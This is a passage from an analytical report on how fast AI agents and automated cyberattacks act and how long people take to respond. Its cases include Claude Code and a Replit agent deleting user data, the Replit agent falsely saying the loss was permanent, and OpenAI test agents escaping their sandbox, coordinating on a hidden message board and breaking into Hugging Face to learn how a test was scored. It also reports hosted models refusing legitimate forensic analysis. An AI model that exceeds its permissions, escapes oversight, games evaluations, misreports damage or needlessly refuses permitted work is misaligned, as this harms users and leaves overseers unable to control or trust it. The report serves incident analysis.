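Speed mattered more in a deletion reported in September 2026. A developer said on Reddit that Claude Code had deleted 48,218 files from a working project in 103 seconds. *«Я кое-что сломал». Claude признался после удаления 48 тысяч файлов* (Antipov, 2026) gives the fullest account.

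The project was software for analysing historical data on stock options. The developer had given the agent 11 repair tasks, and the first ten went without trouble, according to InternetUA's *«Я щось зламав»* (2026). The last was to rebuild a "mirror", a copy of the project where the agent could test changes without touching the original. The agent found that the existing script could not update the mirror, so it wrote another to delete the old copy first. The mirror contained 614 junctions, which look like ordinary Windows folders but lead to folders elsewhere on the disk. The script followed them into the real project and deleted what it found there.

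The script's log recorded 55,550 deleted files, of which 7,332 belonged to the old mirror and were meant to be deleted. The script also damaged the project's stored history, and the developer had no up-to-date copy on another machine. The agent wrote "Craig, stop and read this. I broke something" after the script had finished.

The script deleted an average of about 468 project files a second. An agent deleting them one command at a time, at the median rate on the Harvard cluster, would have needed nine and a half days. The agent only launched the script, so its own pace had little effect on how fast the files were deleted. A person who ran the same script would have lost them just as quickly.

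Unlike the PocketOS request, the script did its damage gradually, so a slower program could have reduced the harm. If it deleted files at an even pace, stopping it after ten seconds would have saved about 90% of the project files, and stopping it after a minute would have saved about 42%. At a twentieth of the speed, it would have taken 34 minutes, long enough for someone to come back from a coffee break and save part of the project.

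But the observer would have needed a reason to stop the script. It was supposed to delete thousands of files, so a screen full of deletions would have looked normal. Someone who knew the mirror held 7,332 files and could see a running count might have noticed the total pass that number after about 14 seconds. By then, if the script was deleting both kinds of file evenly, more than 6,000 project files would already have been gone. Few people would be likely to check that closely on the eleventh task, after ten successes.

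The agent was in no better position if it was waiting for the script to finish. An agent can keep watch if it runs a script in the background. The CyberSec Guru, a small security website, describes an agent that did this, noticed files disappearing and tried to stop the script. The deletion still ran for four minutes, and recovery programs later found the names of the files but none of their contents. The site's account is weak evidence for any general claim, but it suggests that noticing a problem quickly is not enough if the attempt to stop it fails.

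The evidence that 48,218 files were lost is weaker than the evidence for the PocketOS deletion. Antipov points out that nobody has independently confirmed the scale of the loss, and the Reddit post has since disappeared. TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* uses the word "allegedly" in its headline. Nearly all the coverage relies on one developer's description of one log, so the number of articles does not strengthen the evidence.

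### Replit and the code freeze

In July 2025, an agent made by the programming company Replit deleted a production database after its user had told it to change nothing. The user, Jason Lemkin, founded SaaStr, a community for people in the software business. He had been building an application with the agent for more than a week and posting about it on X. He had declared a code freeze, during which nobody may change a program, but the agent ran a command that wiped records on about 1,200 executives and a similar number of companies.

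Lemkin had already given the agent his objection in writing, so more time to intervene would have added little. The freeze failed because it was only an instruction, and nothing in the software blocked commands that changed the live database.

The agent also told Lemkin that he could not undo the deletion, but he tried anyway and recovered the data. As in the PocketOS case, the victim at first believed that recoverable data was permanently lost. A user who believes such a report may spend days rebuilding records that could have been restored, so an agent's false report can delay recovery far more than its speed does.

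Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed that the agent had deleted production data and called it "unacceptable". He said Replit would separate test databases from live ones and was working on a mode in which the agent could plan without changing anything. His admission is good evidence because it went against the company's interest. There is no similar admission in the case of the 48,218 files.

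### Why collections of accidents cannot give a rate

Docker, which sells software for isolating programs from the rest of a computer, has published a series of similar "horror stories" about coding agents. In one, an investor let Anthropic's Claude Cowork tidy his wife's desktop and gave it permission to delete temporary files. It deleted a folder containing 15 years of family photos, between 15,000 and 27,000 files. In August 2026, news sites reported two more cases in which Claude deleted a user's personal folders. One happened during a test of safeguards against such deletions, according to Tom's Hardware's *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards*.

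These reports show that agents with ordinary permissions can destroy valuable data, and some explain in detail how it happened. They cannot show how often it happens, because nobody counts the sessions in which nothing goes wrong. Coding agents started about 110 million pull requests on GitHub in September 2026. If one in a million had led to a lost database, there would have been about 110 such losses that month, and if one in a hundred million had, there would have been about one. The few losses reported in the news are consistent with either rate, since most companies that lose data have no reason to tell anyone.

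There is also no matching count of deletions by people. A database deletion by an agent gets far more news coverage than one by an employee. A useful comparison would count serious deletions per thousand completed tasks, for agents and for people with the same permissions. The Harvard logs come closest to this, but they do not show how many of the deletions anyone regretted.

Individual reports can also be wrong about the cause. One developer accused Claude Code of repeatedly erasing unsaved work, then discovered that the cause was a program the developer had written and left running. Agents are easy to blame because they act on their own and often apologise when accused. A company may also make the opposite mistake and blame an employee for a deletion made by an agent using that employee's account.

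News coverage probably makes agent accidents look faster than they usually are, because news sites pick accidents with times that make good headlines, such as "nine seconds" and "103 seconds". An agent that enters slightly wrong prices for three weeks makes a weaker news story.

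## The speed of cyberattacks run with AI

People who argue that AI has made cyberattacks too fast for human defenders often cite three figures: thousands of requests per second, 27 seconds and 22 seconds. Anthropic has withdrawn the first, and the companies that published the other two did not show that AI was responsible for either.

### The espionage campaign disclosed in November 2025

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic noticed that someone was using Claude Code to break into other organisations' systems. Its report, *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), is the main account. Anthropic blames a Chinese state-sponsored group, which targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and got into a handful of them. Anthropic estimates that AI did 80 to 90% of the work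 and that people stepped in for perhaps four to six important decisions per campaign, where "campaign" seems to mean the attack on a single target.

Anthropic wrote in its announcement of 13 November that the attack peaked at "thousands of requests per second", and some outlets repeated the figure. The next day Anthropic corrected the text to "thousands of requests, often multiple per second". The full report also gives the lower rate.

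The correction changed "thousands" from the number of requests per second to the total number of requests. If the peak consisted of 3,000 requests at three a second, for example, it would have lasted just under 17 minutes. At the rate first published, thousands per second, the same 3,000 requests would have taken about one second.

About 51 agents working at the median rate on the Harvard cluster would produce three requests a second, or 180 a minute. The group ran many copies of Claude Code against several targets at once, so each agent may have been no faster than a student's coding agent. Three thousand requests a second would have required about 51,000 agents working at the Harvard rate. The comparison is rough because Anthropic does not define a request or give the number of agents. A single action, such as launching a scanning program, could have produced hundreds of requests.

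Anthropic writes that human hackers could not have matched this pace, which is true of people typing commands, but a person using an ordinary scanning program can easily send more than a few requests a second. The attackers mainly saved human time. In one example from the full report, Claude worked for 1 to 4 hours and the human operator for 2 to 10 minutes. In another, Claude worked for 2 to 6 hours and the operator for 5 to 20 minutes. An operator who did nothing but review could have kept about 20 such stretches of work going at once.

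The real number was probably lower. Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes made them up, for example by reporting login details that did not work, so the attackers had to check its results. Anthropic estimates the human share of the effort at 10 to 20%, but the times in the two examples imply 3 to 5%. Checking and preparation may explain the difference.

These stretches of work lasted hours, which would have given an alert victim some time to step in. Anthropic took ten days to map the operation and banned accounts as it found them. It does not say how much the attackers achieved during those days. Anthropic is the only source for the case, and it names no victims and publishes no logs. It also has a commercial interest, because it recommends that defenders use AI and it sells AI.

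### Breakout times of 27 seconds and 29 minutes

Breakout time is how long an intruder takes to move from the first system they access to a second one. The first system is often minor, such as one employee's laptop, and the damage usually grows once the intruder gets beyond it. Defenders therefore treat breakout time as a deadline for their response.

The security company CrowdStrike publishes a yearly average breakout time for intrusions by criminals, excluding state espionage. According to its *2026 Global Threat Report* (2026), the average was 98 minutes in 2021, 84 in 2022, 62 in 2023, 48 in 2024 and 29 in 2025. In its press release, CrowdStrike (2026) called a 27-second case the "fastest observed breakout ever". The 2025 average was about 64 times as long.

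CrowdStrike's press release says that breakout times fell "as AI accelerated attacks" and mentions the 27-second record in the same sentence, but CrowdStrike does not describe that intrusion or say that the intruders used AI. An agent working step by step probably didn't carry it out, because at the Harvard rate it would have issued only one or two commands in that time. A script prepared in advance could easily have done it.

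CrowdStrike also reports that attackers who use AI carried out 89% more attacks in 2025 than in 2024, though this measures the number of attacks and not their speed. It found that AI mostly improved attackers' existing methods, and that attackers had not adopted lightly supervised agents "at scale". Intrusions that people carried out by hand kept growing.

In one of those intrusions, criminals talked an employee of an American law firm into giving them access, and began trying to copy data out about four minutes later. That time is also widely quoted, but the defenders had much longer to limit the theft. CrowdStrike's timeline shows the attempt continuing for another 82 minutes, and its staff noticed before the criminals had finished.

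### The 22-second hand-off

Some criminal groups specialise in breaking in and then hand their access to a second group, which may steal data or hold it to ransom. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) summarises the investigations of Mandiant, Google's incident-response business. In those investigations, the median time from first access to hand-off fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025.

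The 22-second figure is typical only of intrusions that involved a hand-off, which made up 9% of Mandiant's 2025 investigations, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*. Kutscher explains that the first group increasingly installs the second group's software during the break-in, so the second group has access almost at once. The change reflects closer business ties between criminals and doesn't show that anyone worked through a victim's network in 22 seconds. Kutscher adds that Mandiant does not consider 2025 "the year where breaches were the direct result of AI".

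| Figure | What it measures | Record or typical value | Role of AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 seconds | First access to movement into a second system | Fastest case CrowdStrike had seen | None reported |
| 29 minutes | First access to movement into a second system | Average for criminal intrusions in 2025 | Some attackers used AI, with no measured effect on the average |
| 22 seconds | First access to hand-off to another group | Median for the 9% of Mandiant's cases with a hand-off | Mandiant credits software installed in advance |

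The figures change meaning as people repeat them. In *Governing at Machine Speed*, Bokkasam and Durgalakshmi (2026) call the 27-second case "AI-enabled lateral movement". They cite it along with Mandiant's 22-second figure to argue that a person who has to read an alert and withdraw access cannot intervene in time. This may be true of the fastest intrusions, but neither figure describes an AI agent.

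Most victims also detect intruders much too slowly for these differences to matter. Mandiant's median dwell time, the time an intruder is present before anyone detects them, rose from 11 days in 2024 to 14 days in 2025, nearly 700 times the average breakout time. A firm that takes two weeks to notice an intruder gains almost nothing if the breakout takes 48 minutes instead of 29. Mandiant's clients are a skewed sample, though, since firms that stop an intruder quickly have less need to hire investigators.

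### Hutchins's objection

Marcus Hutchins, the security researcher who stopped the WannaCry ransomware worm in 2017, thinks the talk of AI attacks at "machine speed" is mostly marketing. In MalwareTech's *Machine Speed is a lie* (September 2026), he points out that criminals have automated their attacks for decades and that language models are among the slowest ways to do it. He writes that WannaCry could have infected hundreds of systems in the time ChatGPT takes to answer "hello".

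He estimates that a newly connected server with nothing on it would probably receive hundreds of thousands of automated hacking attempts a day. At 300,000 a day, that one server would receive three or four attempts a second, which is about the peak rate of the espionage campaign.

People still do much of the work after the break-in, when an intruder looks for a way from one machine to the rest of the network. Hutchins thinks a fairly simple script could do this on most networks. He thinks criminals have not written one because they already succeed often enough and can buy most of what they need from other criminals for less than it would cost to build with AI.

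Hutchins's evidence on cost comes from the UK's AI Security Institute, which tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview on a simulated company network with no active defenders. The model took over the whole network in three of ten attempts. He puts the price at $2,500 to $12,500 per attempt, or about $8,000 to $42,000 per success, and says a criminal could hire several people for that. Stronger models have come out since, so both the failure rate and the price are probably out of date.

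Hutchins also argues that breakout times were falling steadily before ChatGPT appeared at the end of November 2022. CrowdStrike's figures support this only weakly, because they contain just one fall from before that date, from 98 minutes to 84. The later falls were similar in minutes, at 22, 14 and 19, but as percentages the four falls were 14, 26, 23 and 40%, so the most recent was the steepest. These figures are consistent with either a long trend unrelated to AI or one that AI has recently strengthened.

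He bases his claim that most attackers do not use AI partly on more than a decade of studying criminals' systems. CrowdStrike and Mandiant broadly agree with him about 2025, although both sell AI products for defence and would gain from saying the opposite. Investigators often cannot tell from a victim's logs whether a person or an agent chose each command, so they may be missing some cases. Figures for 2025 are also weak evidence about the end of 2026.

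Hutchins's point about response time holds whether or not attackers use AI. After an alarm, someone has to confirm that it is real, declare an incident, agree on a response with other departments and shut the intruder out. The whole process can take days. Even if software raises the alarm instantly and the last step takes only 30 minutes, an intruder with the average breakout time of 29 minutes will already have spread to other machines. Hutchins therefore wants software to cut off the affected machine automatically when an alarm is clear.

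### SQL Slammer

The SQL Slammer worm, a self-copying program also known as Sapphire, began spreading shortly before 05:30 UTC on 25 January 2003. The number of infected machines doubled every 8.5 seconds at first (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm*, 2003). Within ten minutes, the worm had infected more than 90% of vulnerable machines. Moore and colleagues put the total number of infected machines at 75,000 or more.

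At that doubling time, one infected machine would become 75,000 in about two minutes and 20 seconds. The real spread took longer because the worm clogged the networks it used. After about three minutes, the infected machines together were scanning more than 55 million addresses a second.

The median agent on the Harvard cluster would have issued one command in the time Slammer took to double twice, so Hutchins is right about speed by a very wide margin. *Inside the Slammer Worm*, by the same researchers, describes the human response as ineffective. If a team had needed ten minutes to gather, the worm would have nearly finished spreading by then.

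Slammer overloaded networks and knocked out database servers. It did not destroy files, but only because its makers had not written it to. Nicholas Weaver, one of the researchers, said in an announcement from the San Diego Supercomputer Center that a slightly larger version could have erased the hard drives of infected machines.

### What an agent adds

Slammer had one method of attack, which worked only on machines running certain Microsoft database software with a specific flaw. If the attack failed, the worm went on to another address. Anyone who had fixed the flaw was safe from the worm, however fast it spread.

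When a step fails, an agent can read the result and try a different step. In the espionage campaign, Claude used what it found in one system to choose its next requests, and the attackers' records let it resume work days later. This ability to adapt makes an agent useful against a chosen target, where a worm with one method would probably fail. Spies and ransomware gangs usually attack chosen targets, and until recently they needed skilled people to do it.

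An agent's speed should therefore be compared with a human intruder's, but there is very little data for this. Hutchins looked for a reliable comparison of breakout times between AI and people and found none. The AI Security Institute's test recorded how far the model got, an average of 22 steps out of 32, but not how long it took. An intruder's work involves waiting and dead ends, so the difference in speed may be closer to the twofold difference in experiment cycles on the Harvard cluster than to the twentyfold difference in commands.

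The ability to choose new steps also matters less if Hutchins is right that the routes through most company networks are much alike. A script would then be enough to attack the poorly defended majority, and agents would make a difference mainly at firms that had already closed the usual routes. A supplier can also cut off an agent that runs on its hosted model, as Anthropic did, whereas Slammer did not depend on a supplier. Attackers can avoid being cut off by running an open-weight model on their own hardware.

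Attackers can also combine automated scanners with AI agents. The DFIR Report's *Bissa Scanner Exposed* (2026) describes an operation in which a scanner tried millions of targets and confirmed more than 900 successful break-ins. The speed came from the scanner, since an agent trying one target per action, at four actions a minute, would have needed nearly a year to get through two million. One operator used the agent programs Claude Code and OpenClaw to help run the work and manage the results, and then concentrated on selected victims.

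### The PHP flaws of October 2026

In October 2026, many people feared an AI-assisted attack as widespread as Slammer because of two flaws in PHP, a programming language that runs about 70% of websites. Researchers had noticed bugs in 2024 but thought nobody could exploit them. Earlier in 2026, a team at the security firm Calif showed, with help from AI, that attackers could (Whittaker, 2026, *PHP had a rough week for security*).

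Details of the PHP vulnerabilities leaked before the planned announcement, and PHP's maintainers released fixes on Wednesday 21 October. Researchers at Wiz, a security firm owned by Google, wrote that the impact "cannot be overstated" (Alspach, 2026, *5 Things To Know About ‘Critical’ PHP Vulnerabilities Exploitation*). The worry was that attackers with AI would move faster than website owners could install the fixes.

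Attackers first tried to exploit PHP2Shell on 17 October, four days before the patches were released, and mass attempts began shortly after the release, as Arghire (2026) reports in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches*. Such a head start is no longer unusual, since Mandiant estimates that in 2025 attackers began exploiting flaws an average of seven days before a patch was available. Many website operators spent the day of the release working out whether they used PHP at all, according to InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026).

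Few of the attempts seem to have worked. By 22 October Cloudflare had counted millions of them, but German, Dutch and Japanese officials knew of none that had succeeded. Germany's cybersecurity agency explained that PHP2Shell was more complicated to exploit than expected (Constantin, 2026, *PHP2Shell ‘more complicated than expected to exploit’, BSI says*). By 26 October attackers had broken into a researcher's deliberately vulnerable decoy servers, but SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* found no sign of wider success. On 30 October Whittaker wrote that a wave of mass hacks had been "largely averted".

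It is hard to tell how much of this was due to the difficulty of the attack and how much to the defenders' haste. That haste also disrupted services, as Japanese banks went offline and the BBC and the Wikimedia Foundation temporarily restricted access to their sites. In December, Irei (2026) was still asking in *PHP2Shell postmortem* whether the industry had overreacted. The reports also don't establish how many of the attackers used AI, so the episode is better evidence about whether the fear of fast mass exploitation was justified than about how fast agents act.

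The reassuring reports also came early. If the median dwell time (the time before an intrusion is detected) was 14 days, as Mandiant reports, more than half of any successful intrusions from 21 October would still have been undetected when Whittaker wrote. The 4 November headline of *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago* (Ferreira, 2026) described an exploit that "ravages servers". Only a count of compromised servers could settle which description was closer to the truth, and the millions of recorded attempts don't show how many succeeded.

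## The Hugging Face intrusion of July 2026

Between 9 and 13 July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Nobody had told them to, and OpenAI did not find out until a week after the attack ended. Both companies later published timelines with many entries exact to the minute, so the case provides unusually good data on how quickly agents can move through a real company's network and how long people can take to respond.

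### Agents with impossible tasks

OpenAI was testing its models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which a model has to exploit a weakness in a program. OpenAI says in its technical report on the incident that it had switched off some safeguards to measure the most its models could do. ExploitGym includes 198 tasks that no model has ever solved, some of which are probably impossible. Agents that got stuck looked for ways to cheat, and 93% of the tasks they discussed with one another were among those 198.

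OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone, but about 1,200 of them found a way to leave messages for one another on an internal service they all used. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) give the fullest account of what the agents did there in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. The three work for METR and Redwood Research, which study the risks of AI, and they investigated at OpenAI's offices. They counted more than 70,000 messages and files, and found that about 700 of the agents joined the attack. About 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release, and about 5% ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

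Hugging Face believes the agents broke in to steal the test's solutions. Wijk and colleagues, who read the agents' reasoning, think they mainly hoped to learn how the test was scored. Either way, this was misbehaviour rather than misuse, because OpenAI had asked the agents to solve the tasks honestly.

### The agents' clock

Hugging Face published its technical timeline, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), on 27 July. According to its summary, which Schneier (2026) reprints in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, the company recovered about 17,600 of the attackers' actions. These ran from 02:28 UTC on 9 July to 14:14 UTC on 13 July, a span of 107.8 hours, and averaged 163 an hour, or 2.7 a minute. That is slower than the median of 3.53 commands a minute for a single agent on the Harvard cluster.

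The pace varied a good deal from day to day. The daily counts below come from noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*.

| Day | Recovered actions | Average per minute | Main activity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thursday 9 July, from 02:28 | 3,779 | 2.9 | Leaving the test environment and setting up a base on an outside machine |
| Friday 10 July | 1,135 | 0.8 | Looking for a way in |
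| Saturday 11 July | 7,677 | 5.3 | Breaking in and spreading |
| Sunday 12 July | 3,892 | 2.7 | Using stolen credentials on the internal network |
| Monday 13 July, to 14:14 | 1,130 | 1.3 | Copying data out, until Hugging Face cut them off |

Saturday accounts for 44% of the total, but even that day's rate was only about 1.5 times that of a typical agent at Harvard.

The agents' access grew much faster than these rates might suggest. They first obtained internal data from Hugging Face at 04:38 on Saturday, and ran their first command on one of its machines at 16:07. According to OpenAI, they went from that one machine to administrator-level access on several clusters in under 13 hours. According to noze, the biggest jump came at 22:43, when the agents used a stolen credential that had administrator rights on several clusters because of a configuration mistake. As with the token in the PocketOS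 accident, the credential's broad access mattered more than the speed of the agents' commands.

The agents gained access to five customer datasets, read an internal database and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face found no changes to the public models and datasets it hosts. Adrien Carreira, a Hugging Face employee, said the agents had run every destructive request to its cloud systems as a simulation (Forlini, 2026, *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*). The agents therefore exposed data rather than destroying it, although nobody can undo the copying of private data. Agents trying to destroy data might have succeeded by Sunday morning, though they would have met some resistance. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* reports that Hugging Face's controls blocked 84 operations against its stores of credentials and keys.

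### What the 17,600 actions leave out

At the Harvard rate, 700 agents would issue 17,600 commands in about seven minutes. The actions recovered from the whole attack average only about 25 per agent, so the agents must have taken far more actions than were recovered.

Hugging Face reconstructed the actions from logs on the outside machine the agents had used as a base, and matched them with its own records. Much of the agents' other work, such as reading code inside OpenAI's test environment, would not have appeared in those logs. The figure of 2.7 actions a minute is therefore a minimum for the whole group, and cannot be used to calculate any one agent's speed.

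Between the evening of 8 July and the end of 13 July, the agents sent nearly ten messages and files a minute, over three times the rate of recovered actions. The message board's raw record has far more entries, about 1.2 million, because the agents split each file into hundreds or thousands of pieces.

The two companies' timelines also disagree in places. Hugging Face says the agents were running commands with full control of the outside machine at 04:01 on 9 July, while OpenAI says they ran their first commands there at 08:30 and gained full control at 11:34. A difference of a few hours two days before the break-in changes little, but it is a reason not to rely too much on times given to the minute.

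### Why a modest rate was enough

At the Harvard rate of 0.17 commands a minute, one person would need 1,725 hours, or about 43 working weeks, to issue as many commands as the 17,600 actions recovered from the intrusion. Sixteen people working around the clock could have kept up with the agents. The comparison is loose, because a recovered action is not quite the same as a Harvard command, but it gives an idea of how much human labour the agents replaced. Hugging Face writes that a capable human attacker could have found the same weaknesses, according to extracts collected by skybrian in *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*.

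Most of the actions failed, but there were so many that this hardly mattered. Suppose, purely for illustration, that one attempt in 5,000 finds something useful. An agent that makes 25 attempts then has a 0.5% chance of finding anything, while a group that makes 17,600 has a 97% chance. The attack needed several successes in a row, but the same reasoning applies to each step.

The agents also used the message board to share what they found, so others could build on one agent's success and help find the next step. Credentials taken from Hugging Face were on the board at 05:04 on Saturday, 26 minutes after the first internal data came out. Wijk and colleagues found that 533 agents were active on the board during this part of the attack and that over 90% of them quickly joined in. Some assigned work to the others.

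The attack involved so many agents that it continued even after most of them were lost. At around 01:30 on Sunday, many of the agents stopped at the same moment, including the most important coordinators. Wijk and colleagues think that an external process unexpectedly killed them. OpenAI did not yet know about the attack, so this cannot have been a response to it. Activity fell, but the remaining agents continued for another day and a half. About 5,000 of the recovered actions took place on Sunday and Monday.

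All this activity made the attack harder to understand while it was happening. Hugging Face's staff had to connect thousands of weak signals from several systems, and the few attempts that worked were hidden among those that had failed. The attack seems to have succeeded more because the agents were numerous and persistent and shared their results than because any one of them was fast, although Hugging Face describes it as running at "machine speed".

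### Six weeks of warnings at OpenAI

OpenAI had its first chance to prevent the intrusion more than six weeks before it happened. On 26 May, agents in another run reached the internet through a route OpenAI had not intended. Around the same time, an OpenAI team noticed agents using a message board and gaining unauthorized internet access. OpenAI does not describe taking any action in response.

The delay may have made the later agents more dangerous. According to Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, OpenAI began training the "highly persistent" research model on 11 June, 16 days after those observations. The agents that set up the July message board were trained while the earlier board was in use. OpenAI also found that more serious kinds of unauthorised communication rose sharply during one of the model's training runs. Acting in May might therefore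 have changed both what the agents learned and what they could reach.

On Friday 26 June, agents gained administrator control of the service that hosted their messages. The next day, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to unusual activity. Responders correctly traced it to an ExploitGym run whose agents were using the service to exchange messages and reach other systems. The on-call staff then advised that nobody needed to stop the run.

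It is not clear why, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, complains that the technical report contains essentially none of the employees' reasoning. One likely explanation is that signs of hacking looked normal during a test of hacking, much as thousands of deletions looked normal when a script was supposed to delete a folder. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* says that the company initially understood even the July attack mainly as a security issue. Staff looking for a security issue may ask whether an outsider has got in, and be reassured to learn that the activity comes from their own test.

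Commercial pressure may also have played a part. *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* (Marcus, 2026) quotes a summary of a *New York Times* investigation based on emails and accounts from anonymous employees. According to the summary, two employees had told executives that OpenAI was not monitoring its newest models properly during tests. The executives replied that the tests had to go as quickly as possible so that the models could come out on time. This suggests that stopping a test was not an easy decision at OpenAI, though it does not explain what the on-call staff were thinking on 27 June.

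The run continued for another week, until the agents overloaded the service and it went down late on 4 July. This time the responders acted quickly. They opened an incident on 5 July, took the service offline, revoked the agents' credentials, and had a rebuilt version running at 01:16 on 6 July. The rebuild erased the old messages. The incident response leaders still did not understand that the agents had built a message board or why it mattered.

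OpenAI resumed the evaluations on 7 July. The first of the agents that would use the new message board started at about 21:00 that evening, and agents were back on the internet at 00:06 the next morning. The repairs had taken a day or two of work and held for about three hours after those agents started.

### From the alert on 19 July to the shutdown

OpenAI learned nothing useful from the attack while it was happening. On 17 July, the day after Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion, OpenAI contacted the company as a customer to ask whether OpenAI's data was affected. Agents were still active inside OpenAI at the time.

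The decisive alert, about agents attacking OpenAI's own systems, came at 12:03 UTC on Sunday 19 July. Responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37, five hours and 34 minutes later. In the meantime, the agents read 956 stored secrets, such as passwords and access keys, and created a new administrator account. Responders began wider containment on 20 July, removing 22 administrator accounts that agents had made and shutting 311 storage areas used for messages.

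On the same day, OpenAI asked Hugging Face to revoke credentials it had found among the agents' files. Hugging Face had already revoked two of them during its own response, which is how the companies realised they were investigating the same incident. OpenAI stopped all use of the research model on 25 July, and on 29 July it found and shut down one more version from the same family.

OpenAI has since set itself much shorter deadlines. Its monitoring system should notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting concerning activity, and the most serious alerts page someone at any hour. If staff cannot confirm within 30 minutes that an alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity. On 19 July, pausing the agents an hour after the alert would have stopped them at 13:03, before they read the 956 secrets at 14:43.

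OpenAI also says that its current monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That is plausible, but the company is judging its own system with hindsight. A page would have helped only if someone had acted on it, and on 27 June the responders investigated an alert and let the run continue.

These dates come mostly from OpenAI's own account, though the company hired CrowdStrike to check its key findings. Wijk and colleagues did not examine how OpenAI responded, because their agreement with the company did not cover how well its safeguards worked or how it conducted its investigation.

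### Hugging Face's clock

Hugging Face was much quicker. The agents first obtained its internal data at 04:38 on Saturday, and their last recovered action came at 14:14 on Monday, after the security team had cut network access. Its whole response therefore took no more than about 58 hours. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on Thursday 16 July, dates the detection only to "earlier this week".

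Hugging Face's software detected signs of the attack before its staff did. The company uses language models to sort security alerts, and credits this system with uncovering the attack. But the system gave the alert too low a priority and did not page the on-call team, which delayed the response, as Hatagale explains in *Inside the HuggingFace AI Agent Intrusion (Part 2)*. noze describes the failure as a lack of correlation between signals, but agrees that the alert's priority was too low.

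An alert speeds up the response only if someone reads it. Hugging Face has since changed its system so that a serious signal pages a responder within minutes "any day of the week". The wording suggests that inadequate weekend cover was part of the problem, and the agents did most of their damage on a Saturday and Sunday.

### Which delay mattered most

| Period | Length | Main cause of delay |
|---|---|---|
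| OpenAI: from a team noticing the messages on 26 May to taking the service offline on 5 July | 40 days | Decision |
| OpenAI: from renewed internet access on 8 July to the alert on 19 July | 11.5 days | Detection |
| OpenAI: from the alert to stopping the first runs on 19 July | 5 hours 34 minutes | Decision and stopping |
| OpenAI: from stopping the first runs to halting all use of the model on 25 July | about 6 days | Stopping |
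| Hugging Face: from first access on 11 July to cutting off the agents on 13 July | at most 58 hours | An alert that did not reach staff |

OpenAI took longest at the decision stage. The week after 27 June is hard to count as detection, because the on-call staff knew about the activity and which run it came from. There is a stronger case for counting the first row as detection, since the team that noticed the messages in May was not responsible for responding to incidents. *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026) likewise reports that OpenAI both missed warning signs and failed to act on them.

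Stopping the run on 27 June might not have prevented the July attack by itself. OpenAI stopped the activity on 5 July and fixed the weakness it had found, but new agents found another way out soon after the restart. Keeping the evaluations closed until somebody understood why the agents had been communicating might have prevented the attack, though it would have delayed the tests, perhaps by weeks.

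The agents' speed made little difference to OpenAI's chances of preventing the attack. OpenAI had 46 days between the first observations and the break-in. Even agents working at a tenth of the speed would probably have found a way out if nobody had stopped them.

Speed mattered much more at Hugging Face. The agents controlled several clusters just under 13 hours after their first command, and their last recovered action came about 46 hours after that command. If they had taken more than about three and a half times as long over every step, Hugging Face might have cut them off before they controlled those clusters. A team of people might well have been that slow. The agents would also have had much less time to spread, even at their actual speed, if a responder had read an alert on Saturday afternoon and cut access within two or three hours.

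### Using AI to read the log

After the attacking agents lost access, Hugging Face needed to find out what they had done and which credentials they had taken. Reviewing 17,600 actions at one minute each would take a person 293 hours, or more than seven working weeks. Hugging Face instead used AI agents to reconstruct the order of events from the log, list the credentials involved and separate real damage from false trails. The company says this took hours instead of the usual days.

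Nobody did the same work by hand for comparison, so the saving is an estimate. The first results were not final either. The full timeline appeared two weeks after the attack, and Hugging Face corrected it several times. But an early list of stolen credentials is useful even if it has errors, since each credential may let an attacker back in until somebody revokes it. According to noze, a simple search of the logs had found only a quarter of the secrets that the fuller analysis recovered.

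Hugging Face lost some time at the start because the models it tried first, which other companies host, refused much of the work. Forlini names them as Anthropic's Opus and Fable. The analysis required sending the models large amounts of real attack code, and their safeguards could not distinguish someone investigating an attack from someone carrying one out. Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, which it ran on its own machines. This also kept the stolen credentials in the log from leaving the company.

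Hugging Face does not say how many hours it lost to the refusals. It says it is not arguing against safeguards on hosted models, but it advises other companies to choose and test a model they can run themselves before they need it. Providers could also reduce the problem by giving verified investigators access in advance, though they would have to keep attackers from getting the same access.

Wijk and colleagues depended on AI even more heavily. They had six days at OpenAI to study about 1,300 records of agents' work, many millions of tokens long, and spent roughly $400,000 in computing credits to have GPT-5.6 Sol analyse them. They write that the investigation would have been "completely infeasible" in that time without AI.

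The investigators also found the AI's work unreliable. It produced over a thousand pages of analysis, made errors that they did not catch for some time, and often adopted the point of view of the agents it was studying. GPT-5.6 Sol had taken part in the attack, and the investigators could not rule out that it misled them.

The records also had gaps. Most lacked a small part of the agent's activity, and about 7% contained entries that agents had falsified, apparently as small tests. The investigators had to reconstruct when each action happened. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the investigators' report, but the investigators write that nothing important to their conclusions was removed except where they noted it. The count of about 1,200 agents is probably close, because tracing a sample of messages back to their authors suggested that the records covered well over 95% of the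 activity on the board. The investigators' account of why the agents acted as they did is less certain, because it relies more on summaries written by another AI.

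## Knight Capital and the 2010 flash crash

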